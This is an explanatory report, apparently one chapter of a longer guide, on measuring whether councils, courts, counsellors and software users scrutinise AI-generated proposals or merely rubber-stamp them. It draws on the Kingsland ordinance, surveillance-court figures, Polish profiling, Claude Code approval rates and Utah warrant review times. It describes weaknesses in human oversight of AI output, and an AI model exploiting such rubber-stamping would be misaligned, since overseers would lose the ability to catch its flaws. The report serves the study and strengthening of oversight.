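# Measuring How Closely Boards and Committees Scrutinise AI-Generated Proposals

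## What it means for a board to scrutinise a proposal

Many decisions take effect only after a group has approved them. A city council votes on an ordinance, an ethics board on a clinical trial, and a company's directors on a budget. Increasingly, an AI system has written much of the text they are voting on. In March 2026 the council of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of some 20,000 people, voted 3–0 for rules on data centers that ChatGPT had mostly written. ChatGPT produced the first draft in under a minute, according to *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), Steven Hsieh's investigation for Transformer, which was based on the city manager's chat logs. Before the vote, one council member praised the work and said, "I don't know who put it together."

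The ordinance allowed data centers of more than 100,000 square feet only in light industrial and "heavy industrial" zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district (Raw Story, *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'*, 2026). The city had also held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though the city manager, Lee Spell, maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one. The council later rescinded it (Downing, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, 2026). Spell says that every ordinance gets human review (AI Governance Institute, *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told*, 2026). Someone may well have read this one, but any review it got did not stop the city from adopting a law that relied on a district it does not have.

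An approving body is a group that must agree to a proposal before it takes effect, and an AI-generated proposal is one that an AI system wrote wholly or mainly. Scrutiny is examination that would change the decision if the proposal were seriously flawed. Effort alone is not scrutiny, because a committee can spend an evening on a document, correct its punctuation and still be certain to pass it. Such a committee is rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal regardless of whether it is sound.

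A single vote cannot show whether a board's decision depended on the proposal being sound, because that requires knowing how the board would have voted on a version it never saw. The Kingsland council voted on an ordinance with a zoning mistake, and nobody can observe how the same members would have voted on a version without the mistake. An attentive council and an inattentive one would both have passed a sound ordinance. Passing a flawed one is a failure, but careful members also miss mistakes, and a council might reject a flawed ordinance because it dislikes data centers. To detect this dependence, someone has to compare how a board treats many proposals, some sound and some flawed.

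### Four outcomes and three rates

A proposal is either sound or seriously flawed, and the body either approves it or stops it, by rejecting it or sending it back. Take an invented committee that has decided on 100 proposals, 20 of them with a serious flaw:

| | Approved | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Flawed proposals | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| All proposals | 80 | 20 | 100 |

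The stop rate is the share of flawed proposals that the body rejects or sends back, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false-rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that it rejects or sends back, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The catch rate is the share of flawed proposals in which the body identifies the flaw. Measuring it requires reading the committee's reasons as well as counting its votes. Suppose the committee named the flaw in ten proposals, stopped nine of them and approved the tenth anyway. Its catch rate is then 10 of 20, or 50%. The other three of the 12 flawed proposals it stopped went back for an unrelated reason, perhaps a missing signature, and may return with the flaw intact.

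A body that rejects everything has a perfect stop rate, but it also turns away all 80 sound proposals, so it is no use to the people who depend on it. A reviewer can inflate the catch rate in a similar way, because raising forty objections to every document will sometimes hit the real flaw. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, similarly concludes from research on AI advice that a test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

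Subtracting the false-rejection rate from the stop rate gives a rough measure of the dependence, which medical statisticians call Youden's index. For the committee in the table, it is 60 − 10, or 50 percentage points. It is zero for a body that rejects everything (100 − 100) and for one that approves everything (0 − 0). A committee that sent back one in five proposals at random would also score zero on average, although it would approve 80 proposals in 100, as many as the committee in the table. The subtraction gives equal weight to missed flaws and needless rejections, which few real bodies would do, so it is better to report both rates than the difference alone.

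One vote is weak evidence of how a council works, as the same numbers illustrate. Suppose an observer thinks a council is equally likely to work like the committee in the table or to approve everything. The committee approves 80% of proposals and the rubber-stamping council 100%, so one approval raises the probability of rubber-stamping from 50% to 56% (1 ÷ 1.8). If the observer then learns that the approved proposal was seriously flawed, the probability rises to 71% (1 ÷ 1.4), because the committee in the table also approves 40% of flawed proposals. The data center vote is evidence of this second kind, so it gives reason to suspect the Kingsland council of rubber-stamping but falls far short of measuring how closely the council scrutinises proposals.

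### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, offer a theory of why a body that can refuse proposals may seldom do so. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their example, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp the projects of the company's divisions. In their theory, someone with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

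Their model has a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as its management, who proposes a project. The principal learns what the candidate projects are worth with probability E, at a cost that climbs ever more steeply as E rises. The agent learns it with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite, worth B to her. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is therefore

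E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − (cost of learning).

Each small increase in E therefore gains her B(1 − αe) per unit, before subtracting the effort it takes. If the agent is informed nine times in ten and α is 0.9, the gain shrinks to 19% of B. The better the drafter, the less the board gains by examining the draft, and a board that responds sensibly will examine less. The agent then holds real authority whenever he is informed and the principal is not. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also reduce scrutiny: a principal with too many matters to decide ends up endorsing many poor projects, and directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

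Aghion and Tirole's model describes human subordinates, and one of its assumptions fails for a chatbot. They assumed that an agent who had learned nothing would admit it and recommend doing nothing, because a project picked blindly could hurt him too. Under that assumption, an uninformed board can reasonably rubber-stamp a proposal, because the proposer must have known something to make it. ChatGPT will produce a finished ordinance whether or not it has the facts, and it loses nothing if the ordinance is bad.

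### What changes when an AI system writes the draft

In Kingsland, control over the text passed from the city to Spell, and from Spell to the chatbot. While Spell was preparing an ordinance on backflow, the reverse flow of contaminated water into the public supply, the chatbot offered in turn to expand the draft into a complete ordinance, draw up a resolution to set the fees, and produce guidance for staff. Spell answered "yes" each time, Raw Story reported, and the city approved the package almost unchanged two weeks later. It included a $25 annual registration fee that the city's water superintendent said should have been a one-time charge.

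A long and orderly document used to be some evidence that a person had worked on it, but now it is very little. According to the AI Governance Institute, one Kingsland anti-discrimination policy was generated from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed. Nobody had told the council about the AI authorship before its votes. Readers still respond to the old cues. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes how AI-generated text and citations have slipped into official documents elsewhere.

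Proposals are now quicker to draft, but reading them carefully still takes time. More than 40% of US public sector employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28% in the second quarter of 2024, according to figures cited by Transformer, which warned that they show little about how people use the tools. WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026) reported that a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, said in September 2026 that AI had written items on the commission's agenda in whole or in part. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and keep asking for permission, can develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The effect on a council could be a good deal weaker, because a council gets a thicker packet before each meeting rather than repeated requests during a task.

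Whether the drafter knows more than the reviewers depends on the subject. ChatGPT has probably absorbed more zoning law than any member of the Kingsland council. But the council was better placed to know which districts the city has, and the water superintendent knew how the fee should work. The city government had the knowledge to catch both flaws, but the approval process did not use it.

### Automation bias

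Even a reviewer with the relevant knowledge may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured this bias in two samples, one from the United States Military Academy at West Point and one from the general public, by counting cases where participants followed incorrect AI advice. The rates were 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both, participants rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, so distrust of AI may also lead an approving body to turn away sound proposals. The measure of automation bias covered only wrong advice that people acted on, whereas a committee also has to notice what a draft leaves out.

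Other experiments suggest that the size of the bias depends heavily on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI favourably. Objecting to an ordinance takes far more effort than changing a label, because a member has to speak up, give reasons and hold up colleagues who want to move on. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%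 among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. None of these percentages should be used as an estimate for a board, because committee members usually have days rather than minutes to decide and have colleagues who may spot what they miss.

The usual method of measuring automation bias does not transfer easily to boards either. Researchers record a person's own judgement, show them the machine's output and count how often they give up a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes in its study of pathology. Council members seldom write down what they think a data center ordinance should contain before they see the draft, so a tester has no first answer to compare and must instead find out which proposals were flawed.

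### Oversight that works

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people, often spread across an organisation, monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar, is conceptual and does not test whether any particular arrangement works.

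The framework describes three forms of effectiveness, from least to most demanding. In handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they identify inadequate output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, they intervene on faulty output and trust sound output well enough that people and AI together do better than either alone. An approving body mostly does error detection, which the catch rate and stop rate measure. The false-rejection rate adds synergy's requirement to trust sound output. On this account, people can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the power to act. The Kingsland council had that power. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. The stop rate falls short of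 the framework's standard in one respect, because stopping a proposal prevents no harm if somebody carries it out anyway.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. It points out that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality. The article is a perspective piece without new data, but the ambiguity is real, and more votes of the same kind will not show which explanation is right.

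Five kinds of evidence can help measure how closely a body scrutinises proposals. Approval records give the share of proposals the body approves, and traces of deliberation, such as review time, questions and minutes, indicate what members did before they voted. Planted flaws are known errors that a tester puts into otherwise ordinary proposals, while a red-team proposal is a whole proposal that a careful body would reject. A retrospective audit is a new, independent review of proposals the body has already approved, to count the flaws that remain.

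## What approval rates can and cannot show

An approval rate is the easiest of these measures to obtain, because most bodies already record their votes. But calculating it requires several decisions about what to count, and these can greatly change the result. For example, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules in secret on government requests for surveillance, had an approval rate of 100%, 99% or 61% in 2025, depending on how one counts.

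### How to audit an approval record

An auditor first chooses a period and lists every proposal that came before the body in that time, including those that never reached a vote. This requires a rule for what counts as one proposal. Suppose a council passes thirty routine items in a single vote and votes three times on one ordinance, once at each reading. Counting votes would give the ordinance three times the weight of the thirty items combined. It is better to count each item the council could have refused on its own, which makes 31 proposals. If the council sends the ordinance back and later passes a corrected version, the auditor should record both versions, since the council stopped one and approved the other.

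The next task is to code what happened to each proposal. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes annual statistics on the surveillance court, has written rules for this that would suit a committee with little change:

| Outcome | The court's rule | Equivalent for a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | The court made no substantive change to the order the government proposed | Passed as submitted |
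| Modified | The court changed the order in substance, for example by shortening it or adding a reporting requirement | Passed with an amendment that alters what will happen |
| Denied in part | The court allowed some targets or methods but not others | Passed with a section struck out |
| Denied | The court refused, or the government gave up after learning that it would refuse | Rejected, or withdrawn after a warning |

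Withdrawals are the hardest to code. The government must show the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling, so the court can object before a final version exists. If the government then withdraws the application because the court has indicated it would deny it, the Administrative Office counts a denial. But if the court's questions lead the government to add supporting facts without changing the proposed order, the office counts the application as granted, and the figures don't show the court's influence.

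A committee chair may warn a department head that a proposal will fail, and it then never appears on an agenda. An auditor therefore needs drafts and correspondence as well as minutes, and has to record why each proposal was dropped, because one that a department abandoned for lack of money was not stopped by scrutiny. With AI, an official can also generate and discard five versions of a policy in an afternoon. The committee should get no credit for rejecting those versions, although discarding them may help explain why few flawed ones reached it.

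Once the auditor has the outcomes, they split them by author, stakes and member. Minutes often do not show who wrote a proposal, so the auditor may need chat logs like those that came to light in Kingsland.

A single approval rate can hide large differences in how a committee treats high-stakes and routine proposals. Suppose a committee reviews 180 routine purchases and 20 major policies, and approves 190 of the 200 proposals. Its overall rate is 95% whether it approved every purchase and half of the policies, or 95% of each.

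A member's approval rate is how often that person votes yes. A committee of seven that approves every proposal by five votes to two has an overall rate of 100%, though the same two members might dissent each time. A member who always votes yes may still have scrutinised the proposals, since she may have settled her objections with the author before the meeting.

### One court, three approval rates

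The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the government filed 254 final applications with the surveillance court in 2025, for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. Of these, 250 included a request for electronic surveillance. The government withdrew none of the 250, and the court approved them all, an approval rate of 100% that includes eight applications in which the court modified the proposed order.

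The same letter reports the Administrative Office's figures, which are based on the 257 proposed applications the court received. The court granted 157 orders as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three applications in full. If any kind of approval counts, the court approved 254 of 257, or 98.8%. If only approval without a substantive change counts, the rate is 61%.

Critics can cite a 100% approval rate as evidence that the court is a rubber stamp. The Department of Justice replies that the government may change or withdraw an application before filing the final version, sometimes because of the court's questions, and it calls this a "robust interaction". The figures partly support this reply. The court modified 82 orders by one count and eight by the other, so most of the changes seem to have come before the final filing, and the approval rate alone does not show them.

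However, a judge can modify an order by shortening it or adding a reporting requirement without asking whether the government has good grounds to suspect the target. The 82 modifications are evidence that someone read the orders, but they do not show how many weak applications were approved. Outsiders cannot check this because the applications are secret.

Changes in the approval rate from year to year are also hard to interpret. In 2024 the court ruled on 307 applications of the same types and granted 228 of them, or 74%, without substantive change, according to the Administrative Office. The fall to 61% in 2025 could mean that the judges became stricter or that the government sent them weaker applications. The court almost never refuses an application outright, but this could also be a result of strict review, because government lawyers won't write a weak application if they expect the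 court to reject it.

### The missing quantity

All these disputes turn on how many of the proposals deserved to be stopped. Let A be the approval rate and q the share of proposals that are seriously flawed. Let c be the stop rate (not the catch rate, despite the letter) and f the false-rejection rate. Then

A = 1 − [q·c + (1 − q)·f].

The term q·c is the share of all proposals that are flawed and stopped, and (1 − q)·f is the share that are sound but stopped. For the invented committee in the previous section, the formula gives 1 − (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 80%, which matches the table there.

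An auditor who has only the voting record knows A and none of the other three. Here are three committees that each approve 95 of 100 proposals:

| Committee | Flaw rate (q) | Stop rate (c) | False-rejection rate (f) | Flawed, stopped | Sound, stopped | Flawed, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5% | 100% | 0% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lax | 25% | 20% | 0% | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Random | 20% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 4 | 19 |

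The perfect committee receives mostly good proposals and stops every bad one. The lax committee approves four in five flawed proposals. The random committee decides without regard to quality, so it would approve 95% on average whatever the flaw rate. The table uses a flaw rate of 20% for this committee to keep the numbers whole. Youden's index, the stop rate minus the false-rejection rate, is 100 points for the perfect committee, 20 for the lax one and zero for the random one.

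An organisation should therefore not set its committees a target for rejections. The random committee could lower its approval rate to 85% by rejecting more proposals at random, without improving its scrutiny.

### When the approval rate can expose rubber-stamping

The approval rate becomes much more useful once someone has an independent estimate of the flaw rate. Rearranging the formula gives

q·c = (1 − A) − (1 − q)·f.

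The last term cannot be negative, because a body cannot reject fewer than zero sound proposals. So q·c is at most 1 − A, and dividing by q gives

c ≤ (1 − A)/q.

A committee that rejected five of 100 proposals cannot have stopped more than five flawed ones. If 25 of the 100 were flawed, its stop rate was at most 20%. The lax committee in the table reaches this limit because it never rejects a sound proposal. If some of the five rejected proposals were sound, the stop rate would be lower. With a false-rejection rate of 4%, for example, the committee would have rejected three of the 75 sound proposals and only two of the 25 flawed ones, a stop rate of 8%.

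The approval rate sets an upper limit on the share of flawed proposals that a committee stopped, but this limit is informative only when the flaw rate is higher than the rejection rate. If a committee approves 95% of proposals and 5% are flawed, it could have stopped every flawed one. A high approval rate can show that scrutiny is poor but never that it is good, because the proposals the committee rejected may all have been sound.

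Much then depends on the estimate of q, which might come from outside experts who re-examine a sample of proposals. They have to judge the proposals as the committee received them and use the committee's own definition of "seriously flawed". If they also count minor faults such as clumsy writing, q will be too high and the committee will look less careful than it is. Where the estimate is a range, the lower end is the fairest to use. If between 10% and 25% of proposals are seriously flawed, a 95% approval rate implies that the committee stopped at most 50% of the flawed proposals on the lower figure and at most 20% on the higher. An auditor can safely claim only that it stopped no more than 50%.

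### Polish employment offices

The bound applies to a real record from Polish employment offices. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers in a computer, which calculated the profile from those answers and data already on file, 24 items in all. Counsellors could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that they did so in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives a rougher figure of just under one in 100.

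Counsellors accepted 99.42% of the profiles, so they could have corrected no more than the other 0.58%. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, counsellors corrected at most 12% of the wrong ones (0.58 ÷ 5). They could have corrected at least half of the wrong ones only if no more than about 1.2% of the profiles were wrong.

Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, gives reasons to doubt that the software was that accurate. State auditors found that in most of the offices they inspected, jobseekers had trouble understanding some of the questions and the suggested answers were open to interpretation, which could lead to the wrong profile. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 offices, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct assistance better. An error rate of about 1% therefore looks unlikely, but nobody in this account measured it, and the survey asked about the scheme's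 usefulness, not the accuracy of individual profiles. The record justifies a strong suspicion of rubber-stamping, but it does not support a precise stop rate.

The counsellors had reasons not to object. To change a profile, they had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They also had little time, as each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014, and the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Counsellors knew they could change a profile, since 49.3% of them had done so at least once.

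The 0.58% arguably understates the counsellors' influence, because they chose how to put each question and which of the listed answers to tick. The list of 22 reasons why a person might find it hard to take a job did not include homelessness. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some counsellors recorded a homeless person's difficulty as "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills, while others made sure that the person was placed in the third profile whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's later *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022) describes staff who were critical of the algorithm and worked around it without openly correcting it.

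On this view, the override rate counts only open disagreement, and a counsellor who had already steered the answers had less reason to disagree with the result. This is a fair objection to calling the counsellors passive, but it does not show that they were good at finding errors, because steering the answers can make a correct profile wrong as easily as it can fix a wrong one. If the counsellors did steer the answers, they were also approving profiles they had helped to produce.

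The national figure also averages over offices that used the score differently. AlgorithmWatch reports that in many offices the computer made the final decision, while others treated the score as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of the same system, attributes such oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, as well as to the cognitive limits of individual staff. Poland abolished profiling in June 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found some of the provisions unconstitutional.

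The 99.42% is no guide to what a committee would do with AI-generated proposals, because a counsellor with people waiting has much less time than a committee with a week to read its papers. The lesson about making disagreement harder than agreement probably applies better to committees. If a committee must give written reasons for refusing a proposal but not for approving it, some of its approvals will reflect that rule rather than the merits of the proposals.

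### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

In the next record, an AI system makes the proposals and software developers review them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode it asks permission before individual actions, and it can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans.

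People seem to examine plans but approve prompts with little scrutiny. Users see a plan when they have to think about the task anyway, whereas prompts interrupt their work dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex. If so, the way a decision is presented can affect how carefully the same person examines it, and an organisation could improve scrutiny by asking for fewer, larger approvals.

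But the two rates are also compatible with users checking prompts and plans equally carefully. A user who stops 90% of bad proposals and 1% of good ones, of either kind, would reject 3% of prompts if about 2% of them were bad, and 39% of plans if about 43% of them were bad. Neither flaw rate is absurd, because listing the files in a folder can hardly go wrong, while a plan for a new feature can be too ambitious, misread the request or simply differ from what the user had in mind. Many rejected plans may not have been flawed, since turning down a plan is an easy way to give further instructions. Neither the 97% approval rate for prompts nor the 39% rejection rate for plans is therefore enough to show how carefully users scrutinised them.

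The bound does not show how well users screened the prompts. If 1% deserved refusal, users who rejected 3% could have stopped all the prompts that deserved it, or very few. Anthropic's more direct evidence that users stop very few comes from a separate experiment with planted dangerous commands.

The 97% rate, like the surveillance court's, also depends on what is counted in the denominator. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. If an auditor counted the commands that run this way as approvals, the rate would be even higher. But if users mostly exempt commands they know to be harmless, the commands that still prompt are riskier than average, and approving 97% of them is more worrying than it first appears.

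An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%, so the share of prompts that users rejected has fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may be paying less attention, the agent may be making fewer bad requests, or the mix of commands may have changed. Anthropic published the newer figure when it announced that an automated check would replace most prompts by default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review was weak.

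A city council's ordinance is more like a Claude Code plan than a permission prompt, but that similarity may be less encouraging than it seems. A Claude Code user has asked for the plan and will have to live with the result, while many council members first see an ordinance in the meeting packet. Councils also pass routine items by the dozen in a single vote, and those items are close to permission prompts.

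### Comparing AI proposals with human ones

An organisation that worries about AI-generated proposals in particular can compare their approval rate with that of similar proposals from human authors. The auditor pairs each AI-generated proposal with a human one of the same type, with similar stakes, from about the same time and, if possible, from the same department. Pairing removes the crudest source of error, which is that staff may use AI mainly for routine documents that any committee would pass. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for a real committee, so the figures below are invented:

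| Proposals | Flaw rate | Stop rate | False-rejection rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 20% | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| AI: better drafts, same scrutiny | 10% | 60% | 10% | 85% |
| AI: equally good drafts, less scrutiny | 20% | 35% | 10% | 85% |
| AI: worse drafts, less scrutiny | 40% | 35% | 10% | 80% |

A committee whose approval rate is five points higher for AI proposals may be responding sensibly to better drafts, or it may be scrutinising them less closely. The last row is the most troubling because the approval rates are equal even though the AI drafts are flawed twice as often. The committee stops a much smaller share of the flawed AI drafts, which offsets their higher flaw rate. An auditor can distinguish these cases only by estimating the flaw rate separately for each group.

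Matching proposals on length and polish would make matters worse. A chatbot can easily produce both, so the auditor would be comparing AI drafts with the work of unusually careful people, who probably make fewer mistakes than their colleagues. Matching on type, cost and legal effect is safer.

Panels' beliefs about who wrote a proposal can influence their vote. To test this, a tester can give the same text to comparable panels, telling some that a person wrote it and others that an AI system did. Because every panel sees the same flaws, any gap in approval rates beyond chance comes from the label. The gap shows whether panels favour or penalise text they believe is AI-generated. It does not show how closely they read the text, and a gap in either direction could appear even if all the proposals were sound. Where officials use AI without declaring it, as in Kingsland, the label effect may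 hardly matter, since members do not know whether a person or an AI system wrote the draft. Undeclared use also tends to shrink any real gap in the matched comparison, because some of the supposedly human proposals are AI-generated.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests hiding authorship when testing whether one AI system checks another's work independently, and proposes a measure that would also suit committees. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the author's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws inserted by someone else. A committee that missed 60% of an AI system's own flaws and 40% of the inserted ones would score 1.5. A score of 1 would mean that the system's own flaws were no harder for the committee to find than the inserted ones. Ghanem developed the ratio for software, where a program and the tool that tests it may come from the same family of models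 and miss the same flaws. A committee runs a similar risk if its members ask a chatbot to check a proposal that a chatbot wrote.

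## Review time, questions and minutes as evidence

A voting record does not show what members did before they voted, but other records capture some of it. A board portal logs who opened a file and for how long, and minutes record questions, conditions and dissent. These records are better evidence that scrutiny was lacking than that it took place. A member who spent ten seconds on a 50-page policy did not read it, but one who spent an hour may have read every page and still missed a wrong figure.

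### Time spent

Review time is the easiest evidence of scrutiny to collect and the weakest, and the largest study of it concerns search warrants. In Utah, a police officer who wants to search a home or a phone files a sworn statement, or affidavit, through an electronic system, and a judge on call decides whether it justifies the search. The system records to the second when the judge opens the affidavit and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used these timestamps to study 33,465 reviews by about 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding applications that officers withdrew, judges approved over 93% on first submission. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and more than one in ten took a minute or less.

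These times are upper limits, because they include interruptions and the time judges spent completing the warrant. The median affidavit had 979 words, which would take just over four minutes to read at 238 words a minute, the average speed for adults reading non-fiction. The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds. That gap alone is not alarming, because lawyers tend to read faster than other people and only about half of a typical affidavit sets out the facts of the case.

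If judges read affidavits in full, longer ones should take longer. De Figueiredo and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and time among approved warrants (0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). But some judges apparently left files open for hours, and a few such cases can hide a real relationship. The medians for different types of crime suggest that there is one:

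| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median time to approve | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |

The last column divides length by time, so it is a rough guide. Still, judges spent about twice as long on the longest types as on the shortest, at a pace an experienced lawyer could plausibly keep up. De Figueiredo and colleagues also found that length helped predict review time once they controlled for other factors. The median judge may well have been reading quickly rather than not at all.

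The fastest approvals are much harder to defend. Excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, judges approved 1,863 applications in a minute or less, and those affidavits were about as long as the rest. One contained nearly 2,700 words arguing for a night-time search without knocking. The judge approved it in 46 seconds, which would mean reading about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge took 39 seconds to sign a warrant for a "rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" that named no owner or place. On its face, it let police seize any phone that fitted the description. De Figueiredo and colleagues give examples of such errors but not error rates for fast and slow reviews, so the study cannot show how much scrutiny a judge loses by hurrying.

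Utah's judiciary disputes the findings. It told KSL NewsRadio that the data contained inaccuracies and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). Part of the dispute may come from using different averages. The study's mean was 22:45, or 9:03 without the 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours. A few very long reviews raise the mean but hardly affect the median, so a mean of 12 minutes and a median of three could both be right. An auditor should report the median and the share of reviews that were too short for a full reading.

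The Utah judges took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds to deny an application, more than twice as long as to approve one. In principle a denial should be quicker, since one missing element is enough. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. A committee with that habit would be poorly equipped to judge AI-generated proposals, because a chatbot can make a flawed text look normal. However, the judges worked alone and often had to decide urgently, unlike most committees.

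ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged claims for denial when the test did not match an approved diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

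A low average review time can hide a few careful reviews, but it limits how many there can be. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims took about 100 hours. Even if the doctors had spent all that time on a small selection, they could have spent two minutes on each of no more than 3,000 claims, or 1%. In general, the share of proposals that received at least *t* minutes cannot exceed the average time in minutes divided by *t*.

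Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. A federal judge allowed part of a lawsuit over the system to go ahead in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

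### A reading floor for a board pack

An organisation can set a floor for review time by dividing the number of words by a reading speed. A double-spaced page has about 250 words, so at 238 words a minute it takes just over a minute. Suppose a committee of seven receives a 200-page pack that includes a 40-page policy drafted by an AI system:

| | Words | At 238 words a minute | At 650 words a minute |
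|---|---|---|---|
| The AI-drafted policy | 10,000 | 42 minutes | 15 minutes |
| The whole pack | 50,000 | 3 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 17 minutes |

The higher speed is the most generous that de Figueiredo and colleagues considered, and it is closer to scanning than to reading. An auditor who uses it can be fairly confident that anyone whose review time falls below the floor did not read the whole text. Counting words is safer than counting pages, because a dense single-spaced page can hold twice as many words as a loosely spaced one.

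Reading is also only part of the work. If the policy cites 20 laws and figures, and each takes five minutes to look up, checking them adds 100 minutes. The floor for a full check is therefore

(words ÷ reading speed) + (number of checks × minutes per check),

or 142 minutes at the ordinary reading speed. Members can share this work. Suppose the portal shows that five of the seven spent 50, 45, 12, 8 and 5 minutes on the policy and two never opened it. Only the first two had time to read it at an ordinary speed. All seven together spent 120 minutes, which is too little for one full reading and all 20 checks.

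A log of on-screen viewing time will show little activity for members who read on paper or download the file, so the auditor has to ask them how they read it before drawing conclusions. The log can also overstate reading time, and this error is easier to produce deliberately because a member can open the document and leave it unread.

Recorded times can also become targets. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared claims. Later reporting, republished by PNHP, a US doctors' group, describes dashboards that allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Doctors complained, "We can't do these cases in four minutes." Rewarding speed in this way encourages less scrutiny, whatever the organisation's policy on human review.

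### Documents opened

A log of which files each member opened is somewhat stronger evidence than review time. If nobody opened an appendix or had a copy elsewhere, nobody checked it. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company's doctors signed denials without seeing any patient records. Doctors working this way could not have noticed when a patient's history justified the denied test, however long they looked at the screen.

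The most informative files are those the AI system did not write. Comparing the Kingsland ordinance with the city's zoning code would have exposed the missing industrial district, but a member who opened only the ordinance could have noticed the omission only by knowing the code from memory. An auditor can therefore list the outside documents a reviewer would need for each proposal and count how many were consulted. Members can game this measure by clicking on every attachment, so a file someone opened for three seconds should not count.

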